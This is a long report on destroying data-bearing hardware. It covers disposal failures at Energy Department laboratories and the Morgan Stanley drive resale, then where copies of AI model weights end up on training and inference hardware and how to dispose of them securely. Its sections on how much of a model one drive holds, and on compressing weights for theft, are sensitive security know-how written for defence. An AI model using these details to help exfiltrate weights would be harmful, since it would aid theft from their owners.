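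Meanwhile, the laboratory had relied on the documents to remove the item's nuclear material from its accounts. After its own inquiry, it concluded that theft was unlikely because guards had protected the building heavily until August 2007. The National Nuclear Security Administration (2015) found that the laboratory had stopped searching people and vehicles there in April 2006, and that 39 people had access that September. It fined the contractor $192,500. The item's fate was still unknown. A drive's certificate of destruction can be wrong in the same way if someone fills it in from the removal list instead of from the drive itself.

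### Surplus computers with their drives still in

Energy Department sites have repeatedly released ordinary office computers without wiping them. The computers were unclassified, but these lapses show how a site's rules work in routine jobs.

In August 2005 an employee of an Albuquerque television station bought an Apple computer at an auction of Los Alamos surplus. Almost two weeks later, the station reported that the computer still contained laboratory documents. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General found budget papers, time sheets and unclassified instructions for transmitting classified information. The laboratory's disposal contractor had a manual that forbade selling any computer with a hard drive. The inspector general could not be sure that anyone had wiped or removed the drives of seven other computers from the same batch.

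Idaho National Laboratory had sold a computer containing personal information at auction the previous October, according to Route Fifty's *Auditors rap DOE's computer disposal methods* (2007). At the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, staff failed to wipe surplus drives that were due to go to China in September 1999. The site's contractor responded by destroying all its surplus computer equipment, including monitors and keyboards, until critics complained of the waste (Orr, 2000, *Oops'Energy facility fails to wipe data from surplus IT*). GAO's *Information Security* reports that surplus computers at the Department of Energy's headquarters also contained information, and attributes this to a lack of standard instructions, training and checks.

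Inspectors who visited Livermore in 2006 found no leak, but they found practices that could lead to one. The laboratory was disposing of about 5,300 computers a year. It did not always check fax machines and copiers for memory that might hold scanned pages. Staff often overwrote drives only once before giving them to another employee, although the rules required three passes, and many departments kept no record of what they had wiped.

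Livermore was following its own rules, which were out of date. The Department of Energy had issued new ones in February 2004, but an NNSA official told sites to wait for NNSA's version. That took almost two and a half years and, according to the department's Office of Inspector General, was very similar to the department's. Other sites adopted the department's rules instead, and several Livermore officials told the inspectors that this would have been easier.

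### The moving company that sold the drives

The most thoroughly documented failure was at Morgan Stanley's brokerage arm. In 2016 it closed two data centres, in New York State and Ohio, and hired a moving company to take away about 4,900 devices. These included storage arrays with about 1,000 hard drives, some of which held unencrypted customer data. The movers had no experience of destroying data, but they had bid jointly with a specialist recycler, which was to wipe or degauss the devices, resell them and log each one in a database that Morgan Stanley could inspect.

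According to the SEC, the movers stopped using the recycler early in the job and began selling the drives to another firm, without telling Morgan Stanley. The new firm thought the drives had already been wiped. It issued "certificates of indemnification", in which it confirmed only that it had taken possession of the goods and the risk of losing them. The movers forwarded these to Morgan Stanley as certificates of destruction and billed it for wiping that nobody had done.

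Nobody at Morgan Stanley read the certificates, which had the unapproved firm's name at the top, or looked at the database, where new entries had stopped. In its 2017 review, the bank lowered its risk rating for the movers from moderate to low.

Morgan Stanley found out that October, when an IT consultant in Oklahoma emailed to say that he had bought some of the drives in an online auction and could read the data. In 2021 it recovered another 14 drives, 13 of which held at least 140,000 pieces of personal information in total. Most of the drives are still missing. The only evidence that 8,000 backup tapes from one of the data centres were destroyed is an email in which the second firm said it had sent them to an incinerator. The lot number in that email was different from the one Morgan Stanley had asked about.

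Morgan Stanley had sensible rules for most of this. Its policy allowed a vendor to keep backup tapes for no more than 24 hours before destroying them, and called for random sampling and a certificate that named the method. None of the 40,000 tapes the movers handled met those requirements. For arrays that spread each file over several drives, another policy advised against transporting an array's drives together unless the transport was secure. The movers wheeled the arrays out with all their drives in place, and the second firm resold them that way.

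Morgan Stanley discovered a separate loss while replacing equipment at its branches. When it compared its records with what it could find, 42 devices were missing. The devices could encrypt data, but nobody had turned encryption on until 2018, and because of a manufacturer's flaw it then protected only new data.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a banking regulator, fined Morgan Stanley's banks $60 million over the data centres and later device disposals. The OCC (2020) cited poor supervision of the vendor and its subcontracting, and an inadequate inventory of the data on the devices. The SEC added a $35 million penalty in 2022. Resource Recycling reports a further $68.2 million legal settlement, for a total of about $163 million, or more than $30,000 for each device the movers took from the two data centres, including the many that held no data.

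Morgan Stanley's contract entitled it to 60 to 70 percent of the resale price, so its contractors made money from intact drives. A laboratory could easily write the same flaw into its own contract. Morgan Stanley apparently never asked for its share. If it had, someone might have noticed from the missing payments that the recycler was no longer involved.

### Which failures are most common

Surveys of second-hand drives suggest that the Morgan Stanley case was unusual mainly in its size. In the best-known survey, published in 2003, Simson Garfinkel and Abhi Shelat of MIT bought 158 used disks and found that the previous owners had properly wiped only 12 of the 129 that still worked. The researchers needed no special equipment to find data, because most sellers had only deleted files or reformatted the disk, or had done nothing. Careful owners destroy their drives or keep them, so owners in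 general are less careless than these surveys suggest.

The cases here were mainly failures of counting, custody and supervision. Technical faults contributed to two of them, through the encryption flaw in Morgan Stanley's branch devices and the unchecked copier memory at Livermore. Livermore's single overwrites broke the rules but probably made little practical difference. There appears to be no public case of anyone recovering data from a drive that an Energy Department site had degaussed or shredded.

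Some of that imbalance comes from how people discover failures. A missing drive leaves a gap in an inventory, and the buyer of an unwiped drive may complain. But if a degausser is too weak, the drives look normal, the certificates are in order and the scrap goes to a smelter, so nobody has reason to check. Audits also tend to test paperwork, because logs are far easier to inspect than platters. Technical failures are therefore probably more common than they appear from the public cases, though most would do no harm unless someone also got hold of the remains.

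The two most embarrassing discoveries, at the Albuquerque auction and in Oklahoma, depended on the buyers reporting what they had bought. A foreign intelligence service that bought a laboratory's drive would not report it.

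## Where copies of AI model weights remain on hardware

Before a company retires an AI cluster, it has to find the copies of model weights on the hardware. There can be thousands of them, because training a model, testing it and selling access to it all involve loading it onto different machines.

The table shows where the weights are at each of those stages. "Accelerators" are GPUs and similar chips, "host memory" is a server's main memory, and "inference" means running a trained model to answer requests.

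| Place | What ends up there | Survives power-off? | Likely share of a large model on one device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator memory | Weights in use | No | A slice |
| Host memory | Checkpoints on their way to storage, cached models | No | A slice in training, sometimes all of it in inference |
| SSDs in training servers | Recent checkpoints | Yes | Usually under 1 percent |
| Shared file system or object store | Checkpoints and finished models | Yes | Small pieces of many checkpoints |
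| Backup tape | Finished models, selected checkpoints | Yes | Up to all of it |
| SSDs in inference servers | Models in service | Yes | Often all of it |
| Evaluation and research machines | Converted, compressed and retrained versions | Yes, on any local drives | Often all of it |

### Copies made during training

*ByteCheckpoint* (Wan, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes a ByteDance run that trained a model of 405 billion parameters on 8,960 GPUs. ByteDance divided the model into 16 groups of layers and each group among 8 GPUs, so one copy of the weights was spread across 128 GPUs. It ran 70 of these 128-GPU sets in parallel on different data. GPU memory therefore held 70 complete copies of the weights at once, none of which would survive a loss of power.

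In *Optimizing Checkpoint Bandwidth for LLM Training*, Lockwood (2025) analysed more than 85,000 checkpoints from 40 large training runs and concluded that operators save frequent checkpoints to SSDs inside the training servers, then copy them to shared storage at a slower, fixed rate. Most AI training servers have four to eight SSDs.

Lockwood works for the storage vendor VAST Data, which sees the traffic arriving at shared storage but not what happens inside the servers, so Lockwood is inferring that they use local SSDs. Other designs do not use local SSDs for checkpoints. The system in *DataStates-LLM* (2026) holds each checkpoint in host memory and writes it straight to a parallel file system. The system in *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) keeps small, frequent checkpoints in the memory of a server and its neighbours, and sends full ones to remote storage. To know whether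 a training server's SSDs ever held weights, its owner has to find out how each job saved its checkpoints, including jobs that ended years ago.

ByteDance puts new checkpoints on SSDs in shared storage and later moves them to hard disks. Old copies may remain on the SSDs after the move. Because the file's path stays the same, a directory listing doesn't show that the weights were ever on the SSDs. The company keeps every checkpoint so it can trace how a model developed.

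Checkpoints also end up on other machines. Over six months, ByteDance's platform rearranged checkpoints for a different set of GPUs 19,844 times for evaluation, 13,080 times for a new stage of training, and 1,870 times to resume a run. That is about 190 times a day, though the platform also trains image and video models, many of them probably small. Under the company's older method, a separate job downloaded the checkpoint, rearranged it and uploaded a second version. The newer software rearranges the checkpoint while loading it, which avoids storing a second copy. Developers can still save checkpoints to a local disk when debugging, and a central inventory is most likely to miss those copies.

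Reinforcement learning also sends weights between machines. In this kind of training, the model attempts tasks, a scoring system grades the attempts, and the software adjusts the weights. *WeightBridge* (2026) describes how the training machines send updated weights to separate machines that make the attempts. In *AReaL-DTE* (2026), sending an update for a 30-billion-parameter model within one cluster took about 12 seconds with a new method and 59 to 89 seconds with two existing ones. Versions that passed the weights through a disk were slower still and left more copies behind.

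### Copies made for users

A company running inference wants its models stored close to the accelerators so that a new server can start answering quickly. According to *λScale* (2025), large platforms typically host thousands of models, too many to keep in host memory, but SSDs can hold more. *PipeBoost* (2025) describes one system, ServerlessLLM, that uses both host memory and SSDs. According to *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work* (2026), on a record of real requests, the model was not in host memory for 20 to 46 percent of ServerlessLLM's loads. In those cases, the weights had to come from an SSD or over the network.

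In *Breaking the Ice* (2026), starting a model from SSDs took only about 4 percent longer than starting it from a copy in memory, because most of the startup time went on other work. The delay can be larger for big models. *λScale* reports that loading a 70-billion-parameter model from an SSD took more than 30 seconds, about ten times as long as loading it from host memory. Even so, operators have good reason to choose SSDs because they are cheaper than memory, and SSDs keep their contents without power.

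Future accelerators may also retain weights. *HyPAIC* (2026) proposes a personal computer that would run trillion-parameter models using high-bandwidth flash, a fast form of flash memory meant to work closely with the processor. Unplugging such a machine would not erase the weights, so its owner would have to treat the processor board as a storage device.

### How large the copies are

A model with one trillion parameters needs 2 terabytes for its weights at 16 bits, or two bytes, each. A full training checkpoint is much larger because it includes the state of the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights. The usual optimizer, Adam, keeps two running averages for every parameter, and the training software normally keeps a more precise 32-bit copy of the weights as well:

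1 trillion × (2 + 4 + 4 + 4) bytes = 14 terabytes

The total falls to 12 terabytes without the 16-bit weights, which the software can recreate from the 32-bit ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also leaves them out and gives 840 gigabytes for a 70-billion-parameter model.

Benchmark figures are a little higher. MLCommons, an industry group that tests AI hardware, puts a trillion-parameter checkpoint at 15 terabytes, of which 13.2 are optimizer state. Its results page, *MLPerf Storage*, gives 18 terabytes. The test model may have more than a trillion parameters, since the largest one in the 2026 round had 1.25 trillion. StorageReview's *MLPerf Storage v3.0* reports that one vendor wrote that model's checkpoint in 17.74 seconds at 877.5 gibibytes a second, which works out to 16.7 terabytes, or 13.4 bytes per parameter.

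Someone who only wants to run the model needs just the weights. The optimizer's averages are useful for continuing the training run.

The number of checkpoints that accumulate depends on how often the company saves them and how long it keeps them. In an 800-billion-parameter run that Lockwood studied, a checkpoint reached shared storage every 40 minutes, or 36 times a day. MLCommons estimates that a cluster of 100,000 accelerators should save one every minute and a half, which for its trillion-parameter model is more than 14 petabytes a day. The two rates are compatible if most of the frequent checkpoints never leave the training servers.

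Suppose a trillion-parameter run lasts 90 days and sends a 14-terabyte checkpoint to shared storage every 40 minutes:

| What the company keeps | Checkpoints at the end | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 3,240 | 45 petabytes |
| One a day, plus everything from the last week | 335 | 4.7 petabytes |
| One a day | 90 | 1.3 petabytes |

ByteDance's policy corresponds to the top row. Scality, another storage vendor, suggests something closer to the bottom row, with every daily full checkpoint kept and hourly files that record only changes kept for a week. The hourly files can be small when little changes, but a large training run adjusts nearly every weight at every step, so they may save little space.

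These totals count each checkpoint once. HDFS, the file system ByteDance uses for formal training jobs, stores three copies of everything by default, which would turn 45 petabytes into 136. A second data centre or a tape backup adds more. Looking only for the finished model is not enough, because a checkpoint from the last few days of training is probably almost as capable before the final tuning.

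### How much of a model is on one drive

Large systems divide a model in several ways, and each affects what the finder of a single drive would get.

**Sharding** is how training software divides a model among accelerators. When a server saves a checkpoint to its own SSDs, it normally saves only its own shard. In MLCommons' trillion-parameter test, the shard for a server with eight accelerators is 144 gigabytes, under 1 percent of the checkpoint. A server with 30 terabytes of SSDs could accumulate about 200 such files, but they would be successive versions of the same shard. It would have other shards only if it had taken over a different part of the job, for example after another server failed.

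**Striping** is the file system's division of each file among drives. On a system with 1,000 drives, a 14-terabyte checkpoint leaves about 14 gigabytes on each, or 0.1 percent. Keeping many checkpoints changes the picture, however, because each one may put a different part of the model on the drive. If the system has *N* drives and places the pieces at random, the share of the model's parameters that appears at least once on a given drive after *n* checkpoints is about

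1 − (1 − 1/*N*)^*n*

With 1,000 drives and the 335 checkpoints in the table's middle row, that is 28 percent of the model. The checkpoints from the last week alone would account for 22 percent. The pieces would come from different moments, but weights usually change slowly near the end of training, so they might fit together fairly well. Nobody seems to have tested whether such a combination is useful, and the finder would still be missing most of the model.

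**Erasure coding** protects against drive failures without storing whole extra copies. An eight-plus-two scheme cuts data into eight pieces and calculates two more from them, so that any eight of the ten are enough to rebuild the original. The eight data pieces are usually left unaltered, so erasure coding is not encryption. It matters most when many drives go missing together, as when Morgan Stanley's movers sold storage arrays with all their drives still in place. Someone who bought a random half of the drives from an eight-plus-two system would have half the data outright and could rebuild only about 1 percent more. With 90 percent of the drives, they could recover nearly 98 percent of the data.

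None of this helps when a single drive holds the whole model, which is increasingly practical. Operators often store weights at about 4 bits each to save memory, and at that precision a trillion-parameter model takes 562.5 gigabytes, according to *HyPAIC*. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. It is a 1.56-terabyte download (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*) and would just fit on one of the 1.6-terabyte SSDs in Sierra's nodes, which date from 2018. One of the storage systems in the 2026 benchmark used 15.36-terabyte SSDs, each of which could hold a full 14-terabyte checkpoint or 27 copies of the 4-bit trillion-parameter model.

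Whether a drive in an inference server holds a complete copy of a model's weights depends on how the operator set up the server. *Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control* (2026) calculates that dividing Kimi K3 among 32 accelerators puts 48.75 gigabytes on each. With eight accelerators per server, four servers together run one copy of the model, and each needs only 390 gigabytes of the weight file. But giving every server the whole file is simpler, and many operators probably do. If a server stripes the whole file over four SSDs, each SSD holds a quarter of it. If the server mirrors the file, as the test machine in *Breaking the Ice* mirrored its data, two or more drives may each hold the whole file.

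A model can be made far smaller if whoever compresses it is willing to repair it afterwards with further training. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) examines how much a thief could shrink a model this way before sneaking it out over a network. The paper reports compressing a model of 1.5 billion parameters to 1.15 bits per parameter, about a fourteenth of its 16-bit size. After retraining on a billion tokens (short pieces of text), or about 0.01 percent of its original training data, the model lost only 1.6 percent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. At 1.15 bits per parameter, a trillion-parameter model would take up 144 gigabytes, which fits on a memory card. However, the experiments used small models, and a company has no obvious reason to keep a copy in this form, so finding one on a drive would suggest that somebody had been planning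 to steal the model.

Someone who found a complete copy might not need a data centre to use it. *DeepInfer-Mac* (2026) describes running a 337.6-gibibyte model with about 750 billion parameters on a laptop with 24 gigabytes of memory. The laptop has to read weights from its SSD while the model runs, so it is presumably much slower than a server, but speed matters little to someone who wants to study the model.

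### What a partial copy is worth

A discarded drive from a training cluster would usually yield a small part of a large model. In their threat model, Brown and colleagues assume that partial weights are far less valuable than complete ones. That seems right, but they did not test it.

A language model passes its input through a series of layers, and Kimi K3 has 93. Someone with only a few layers can't get sensible text out of them. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* page, the model also has 896 "experts", parallel blocks of which it uses 16 for any one token, plus 2 that every token shares. A copy missing some of the experts, however, could probably still run, with gaps in what it did well.

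The closest experiment to using a fragment of a model's weights involved small image-recognition networks. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) describes an attempt to work out a network's weights from the power a chip consumed while running it. The researchers recovered all of an 11-layer network but could not fully extract a 21-layer one, even with ten times as many measurements. They then trained their own version, starting from the lower layers of a partly recovered network. It came within 1.1 percentage points of the original's accuracy with less training data than a version trained from scratch would have needed. The partial copy also helped them make altered images that fooled the original.

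Comparing partial weights with training from scratch makes them look more useful than they probably are for a language model, because anyone can download a strong model such as Kimi K3 and continue training it. A stolen fragment would be worth having only if it gave better results than starting from the free model, and there appears to be no published test of that.

The compression results don't settle the matter either. They suggest that a model can tolerate large errors in its weights as long as every part is roughly preserved, whereas a fragment from a drive has exact numbers for a small part of the model and nothing for the rest. The results are more relevant to the buyer who has 98 percent of a system's data, since some retraining might well repair gaps that small.

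A fragment can also reveal things other than weights. In ByteDance's format, every checkpoint has one small file that describes all the pieces of the model, including their names and where they belong. This file would reveal much more about the model's design than the attack in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), which uses carefully chosen queries to recover a model's width and its final layer, up to a mathematical transformation. Checkpoints can also include samples of training data. ByteDance saves the queue of data waiting to enter the model, which can reach 20 gigabytes in video training. For a company that trains on private documents, leaking a few readable gigabytes of that queue could be worse than leaking 1 percent of the weights.

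### How weights differ from weapons data

Weapons data stay valuable for much longer than model weights. The United States carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1992, and Los Alamos still relies on the results, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. Weights lose much of their value once someone gives away an equally good model. Dellinger (2026), in *The Great Freakout Over Open-Source AI Has Begun*, reported that Kimi K3 matched models from Anthropic and OpenAI on benchmarks when it appeared in July 2026. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, rated it about equal in coding to the best public models of the first quarter of that year. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) describes Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's R1, an open model from January 2025, as close to the leading models of their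 day on popular benchmarks.

On that evidence, stolen weights might give whoever obtains them a lead of several months to a year over publicly downloadable models. That lead could grow if companies stopped releasing their best models, and Ball was surprised that China still allows such releases. Old weights can also help an attacker find weaknesses in a newer model built on them.

The age of the hardware is a poor guide to the age of the weights, because operators load new models onto old servers. A drive that fails in an inference server may contain a model that the company released last month or has not released at all, but a drive that has sat in a locked store for two years probably contains weights that few people would pay for. Failed drives that leave during normal service are therefore a bigger risk for weights than one would expect from their small number. Delaying disposal reduces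 the harm from leaked weights, although a two-year delay does almost nothing to reduce the harm from a leaked warhead design.

Losing one fragment of storage media, or even one striped drive, is a much smaller loss for the owner of a large AI model than for a weapons laboratory. A 2 mm fragment of disk platter could hold a weapon's entire input file, but at most 0.08 percent of a trillion-parameter model's 16-bit weights. A flash fragment of the same size could hold 10 gigabytes, or 0.5 percent of those weights. Small models are an exception, because 10 gigabytes is enough for all the weights of a 5-billion-parameter model, although the drive's controller would normally have spread them over several chips.

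The greatest difference between a laboratory and an AI company is the number of copies. A laboratory tries to limit which people and machines can hold its data. At Los Alamos, Gary Grider showed Vox's reporter a shelf of magnetic tapes behind glass and said, "The world's nuclear information is right in there." An AI company has to put its model weights, its most valuable file, on every group of machines that serves customers. If it ran a model the size of Kimi K3 on 100,000 accelerators, with each copy spread across 32 of them, accelerator memory would hold 3,125 copies. If each of the 12,500 servers also stored the whole file, there would be at least 12,500 copies on SSDs.

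Classified data and secret AI model weights have begun to share hardware. According to Vox, OpenAI staff with an armed escort carried the weights of the company's o3 model to Los Alamos in locked metal briefcases in May 2025, for use on the Venado supercomputer. That August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that the model was running on Venado, which had moved to a classified network. The laboratory will have to treat the machine's drives as classified when it retires them, which should also protect OpenAI's weights. There is no public account of what happened to the storage devices in the briefcases.

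Vox also reports that AI models are now trained on data from the old nuclear tests. A model trained on classified data may be able to reproduce some of it, so the laboratory would presumably classify the model's weights too. The weights would stay sensitive for as long as the weapons data, even after the model was obsolete.

### Known cases

There appears to be no public case of anyone recovering a company's secret model weights from discarded hardware. The extraction experiments above used queries to running models or measurements of their power use, and Brown and colleagues studied theft over a network.

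The lack of cases is only weak evidence that companies dispose of their drives well. Most of the large clusters built for today's language models are too new to have been retired, so most of their drives have yet to reach the second-hand market. Even an honest buyer might not recognise model weights, which are stored as a few very large files of numbers with no names or account details to cause alarm, and would probably reformat the drive.

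## Applying the laboratories' practice to AI hardware

The Energy Department's contract clauses and the federal rule on destruction equipment don't bind an AI company unless it handles government secrets, so it can largely choose how strict to be. Its hardware is similar enough for the laboratories' methods to apply. NIST's draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026) notes that supercomputers have strongly influenced the design of AI data centres. But an AI company has far more copies than a laboratory does, and it often doesn't own the machines that hold them.

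### What security frameworks ask for

*Securing AI Model Weights*, published by the research organisation RAND (2024), sets out the best-known framework for protecting weights. It defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, and each lists measures that should stop a more capable class of attacker than the level before. For example, SL3 should stop criminal syndicates and malicious employees, and SL5 should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

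RAND warns that storage devices thrown away "without being wiped, shredded, or otherwise destroyed" give attackers an easy, low-risk opportunity to obtain model weights. It also warns about forgotten copies, such as checkpoints left over from training. Its detailed measures for the first three security levels include shredding printed documents, but no specific instruction about drives.

RAND covers drive disposal by reference to other standards, so a security team that worked only from RAND's own list could miss it. At SL3, RAND asks companies to implement NIST Special Publication 800-171, which requires contractors that hold sensitive unclassified government information to sanitize or destroy media before disposal or reuse. SL4 adds FedRAMP High, the strictest federal baseline for unclassified cloud services. SL5 calls for protection equivalent to that for Top Secret information, which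 would probably mean destroying drives by NSA's methods.

A non-profit group called the SL5 Task Force is turning the highest level into a standard. The first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and new chip features. It has no controls on sanitizing media or disposing of components. The full version should include them, because it will build on the Defense Department's requirements for cloud systems that hold secret data.

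Some parts of disposal need years of notice. A company that signs a hardware contract in 2026 without the right to keep its drives may be bound by those terms until the hardware retires, and by then the manufacturer may no longer be able to supply a statement of volatility. Leaving the rest until later is understandable, since a company can buy a disintegrator much faster than it can get a chip redesigned.

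The draft would also have hardware limit how fast data can leave the rooms that contain the weights, which makes disposal more important. RAND gives 400 kilobytes an hour as an example of such a limit. At that rate, a 562.5-gigabyte copy of a trillion-parameter model would take about 160 years to leak out, but a technician could carry it out on one SSD. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes another network barrier, the data diode, which lets data flow in only one direction but also can't stop someone from walking out with a drive.

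Thiergart and colleagues would require staff to use encrypted physical media for any transfer that exceeds the network limit. Each of these transfers would create more drives or tapes to track and eventually destroy.

The AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) deals with the end of a model's life more directly. It offers AI companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act. Companies that sign it agree to protect their most advanced models until the parameters are publicly available or "securely deleted". The commitment itself doesn't specify a method of deletion.

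According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the code also calls for a secure internal registry of every device and location where an unreleased model's parameters are stored. The registry would be similar to the laboratories' inventory and would give a company a list to work from when it retired a cluster. The code's requirements for advanced models will apply to few companies. The chairs who led the drafting had assumed about 5 to 15, according to their statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page.

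The security commitment exempts a model if anyone can download a more capable one. This reasonably accounts for how quickly weights lose their value, but it is less useful for deciding what to do with a particular drive, which may have held several models, including one the company has never released.

NSA seems to set a lower standard for disposing of AI data than classified data. Verity Systems' *New NSA-Led AI Report Recommends Secure Data Erasure for Retired Storage Devices* describes joint guidance from the agency's Artificial Intelligence Security Center on protecting the data used to develop and run AI systems. As the title indicates, the guidance recommends erasing retired drives, whereas NSA's manual for its own drives requires destroying them.

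AI developers also publish safety frameworks, which match a model's capabilities to the precautions the company promises to take. Google DeepMind has used RAND's levels to set the security goals in its framework. These frameworks mainly cover which attackers a company should be able to resist. Instructions for handling a failed SSD are more likely to be in the company's internal procedures or its contracts with data centres.

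### What cloud operators and chip vendors offer

Many AI developers rent at least some of their computers, so the cloud operator's disposal practice matters as much as their own. Amazon Web Services says it decommissions storage media using techniques from NIST Special Publication 800-88 and keeps media that held customer data under its control until then. Google says it overwrites retired drives and checks the result, then crushes or shreds any it can't erase.

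These practices are sound for ordinary business data, but they don't meet NSA's rule because a drive that passes its erasure test can go back into use. Amazon's promise is also less specific than it used to be, since NIST removed most of the techniques from its guide in 2025. A customer with valuable model weights should ask which method the operator uses on each type of drive.

Amazon also routinely uses key erasure. On many of its servers, special hardware encrypts the local SSDs and destroys the key when a customer stops or terminates the rented machine. The next customer can't read the data left on the drive, and no technician has to touch the drive.

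Nvidia has sold plans that let customers keep failed media. Its SSD-only plan is probably the better buy for protecting model weights, because accelerators cost much more to replace than SSDs.

### Which laboratory practices suit an AI cluster

Suppose a company has 100,000 accelerators in 12,500 servers, with ten SSDs in each server. That makes 125,000 SSDs, not counting shared storage. Assume for illustration that each SSD costs $2,000 and the whole cluster costs $5 billion, or $50,000 per accelerator.

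Keeping failed drives is easy to justify, even though sending one to a repair centre would save $2,000. A failed drive from an inference server may contain a complete copy of the company's newest model, and staff may have no way to wipe it. If 1 percent of the SSDs fail each year, the company will have to replace 1,250, or about 24 a week, at a cost of $2.5 million a year. Over five years, that comes to 0.25 percent of the price of the cluster.

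A parts inventory is also worthwhile and should be easier than it was for Sierra. The company's 12,500 servers are nearly identical, so it can study one and apply the results to the rest, as long as it checks for substituted components. It should look closely at the network cards, because some are small computers with their own flash storage.

Finding out where the weights have been is harder. *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, mentions that researchers sometimes still keep weights on their own hardware and laptops, which an inventory of the data centre would miss. RAND's SL2 requires a company to prevent unauthorised copies or regularly search its network for them. At SL3, no more than 20 people should be able to copy the full weights, and several people, including a senior executive, must approve each new copy. Unless a company keeps records of copies from the start,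 it won't know which drives have held weights and will have to assume that any of them could hold a model.

Destroying every non-volatile chip makes less sense for an AI company than for a weapons laboratory. A 32-megabyte firmware chip could hold less than 0.01 percent of a trillion-parameter model, even at 4 bits per parameter. RAND doubts that a fragment as large as 1 percent of a model's weights needs protection. The company still has to worry about passwords and encryption keys on these chips, but it can make most of these credentials useless by changing them on its other systems.

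SSDs and shared-storage drives, by contrast, can hold a useful share of a model. RAND suggests that stealing about 25 percent of the weights of a mixture-of-experts model might give a thief dangerous capabilities. A single drive in a 1,000-drive file system could accumulate about that share over many checkpoints. The pieces would be scattered through the model, so they would probably be much less useful than complete experts making up 25 percent of it, but nobody has shown that they would be useless.

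Drives also contain the company's code and research notes, and destroying the drives protects these as well as the model weights. A later report from RAND extends its framework to "algorithmic insights", the techniques and design knowledge that make better models possible, and notes that they are much harder to contain than weights. A readable page about a training method could be more valuable to a competitor than several gigabytes of weights.

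Counting drives and witnessing their destruction is inexpensive and worth copying. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) includes sophisticated insiders among the threats to AI data centres, and the insiders who remove drives have an unusually good opportunity to steal them. If the company could account for 99.9 percent of its SSDs, 125 would still be missing, and any one of them might hold a whole model.

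Thiergart and colleagues already propose requiring two authorised people in the most sensitive areas and a constant escort for vendors' staff. The same two people could count the drives. RAND says that reporting a lost device should be easy and free of blame. Such a policy might have shortened the delay in reporting when Los Alamos lost its two drives in 2000.

### How long it would take to destroy 125,000 SSDs

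The table uses the drive-handling times from Oak Ridge and the minimum speed that NSA sets for its listed disintegrators.

| Job | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Remove and log the drives | Two minutes each | About 4,200 hours, or 26 working days for 20 people |
| Shred them coarsely | 3,500 a day, the maximum for Oak Ridge's shredder | 36 days |
| Shred them at Oak Ridge's overall pace | 1,000 a day | 125 working days |
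| Grind them to 2 mm with one machine | 100 an hour, ten hours a day | 125 days |
| Grind them to 2 mm with five machines | The same speed for each | 25 days |
| Replace every drive | $2,000 each | $250 million, or 5 percent of the cluster's price |

The grinding times are the better basis for planning because Oak Ridge was shredding hard disks, and the same machine might leave an SSD's memory chips whole. With five disintegrators and 20 people removing drives, grinding would take about as long as removal, so the company could destroy each day's drives soon after removing them. With only one disintegrator, the company would still have nearly 100,000 loose drives to destroy when the racks were empty.

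The replacement cost depends heavily on the price of flash, which can change a great deal from year to year. If *P* is the price of an SSD and *C* is the cost of the cluster per accelerator, the share is

1.25 × *P* / *C*

because the cluster has 1.25 SSDs for every accelerator. At $1,000 per SSD, the share would be 2.5 percent, and at $4,000 it would be 10 percent.

Replacement cost overstates the company's loss at the end of the cluster's life. Its next cluster will normally come with new drives anyway, so what it loses by destroying the used SSDs is their resale value. If that is a fifth of the original price, the loss is $50 million, or 1 percent of what the company paid for the cluster. Labour and machinery would add to this, but 4,200 hours of work is a minor expense at this scale.

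### Selling the accelerators and returning broken ones

Livermore had Sierra's processors shredded after seven years of use. An AI company would lose far more by shredding its accelerators, because it may retire them while other people still want to buy them. If each used accelerator sold for $4,000, the 100,000 in this example would bring in $400 million, eight times as much as the SSDs.

The company can destroy the drives and still sell the accelerators. Staff would remove the SSDs, any cards with their own flash storage and any backup batteries, then clear the accelerators' memory by cutting the power for the hour that NSA requires. The accelerators would still contain small non-volatile chips, which the company could reset or rewrite if the manufacturer provides a way.

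Broken accelerators can go back under warranty for the same reason. Their memory empties when it loses power, even if the accelerator no longer works. LLNL took a similar approach with its everyday clusters. If 5 percent of the company's accelerators failed each year and a replacement cost $30,000, keeping the broken ones would cost $150 million a year, 60 times as much as keeping failed SSDs.

This separation may become harder as accelerators gain security features. Thiergart and colleagues want each accelerator to have a protected store for encryption keys and a permanent identity, which the manufacturer might write into tiny fuses on the chip. An accelerator could then prove to the owner of sensitive data that it is genuine and running approved software before it receives the data.

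Cutting the power wouldn't erase that identity and might not erase the stored keys, so someone who bought a used accelerator might be able to present it as part of the seller's cluster. Before selling an accelerator, the company should delete the keys and remove the device from every list of trusted hardware. If manufacturers start building accelerators with high-bandwidth flash, the company may have to destroy the flash too, which would leave an accelerator with no resale value if staff can't remove its flash first.

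### Rented hardware and other companies' sites

A company that rents its servers usually has no right to remove or destroy their drives. On an ordinary cloud service, the operator may give the same machine to another customer within minutes. RAND's SL3 requires that machines storing weights not be shared with other organisations. Dedicated machines make disposal easier to negotiate, because the developer and the operator can agree on exactly which drives are involved, though they don't solve the problem by themselves.

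The developer could ask to buy the SSDs when the rental ends. In the example, the owner would presumably want at least the drives' $50 million resale value. Alternatively, the contract could require the operator to destroy the drives in front of the developer's witness and supply a certificate listing every serial number. The end-of-life terms that Los Alamos wants for its next large machine are a useful model.

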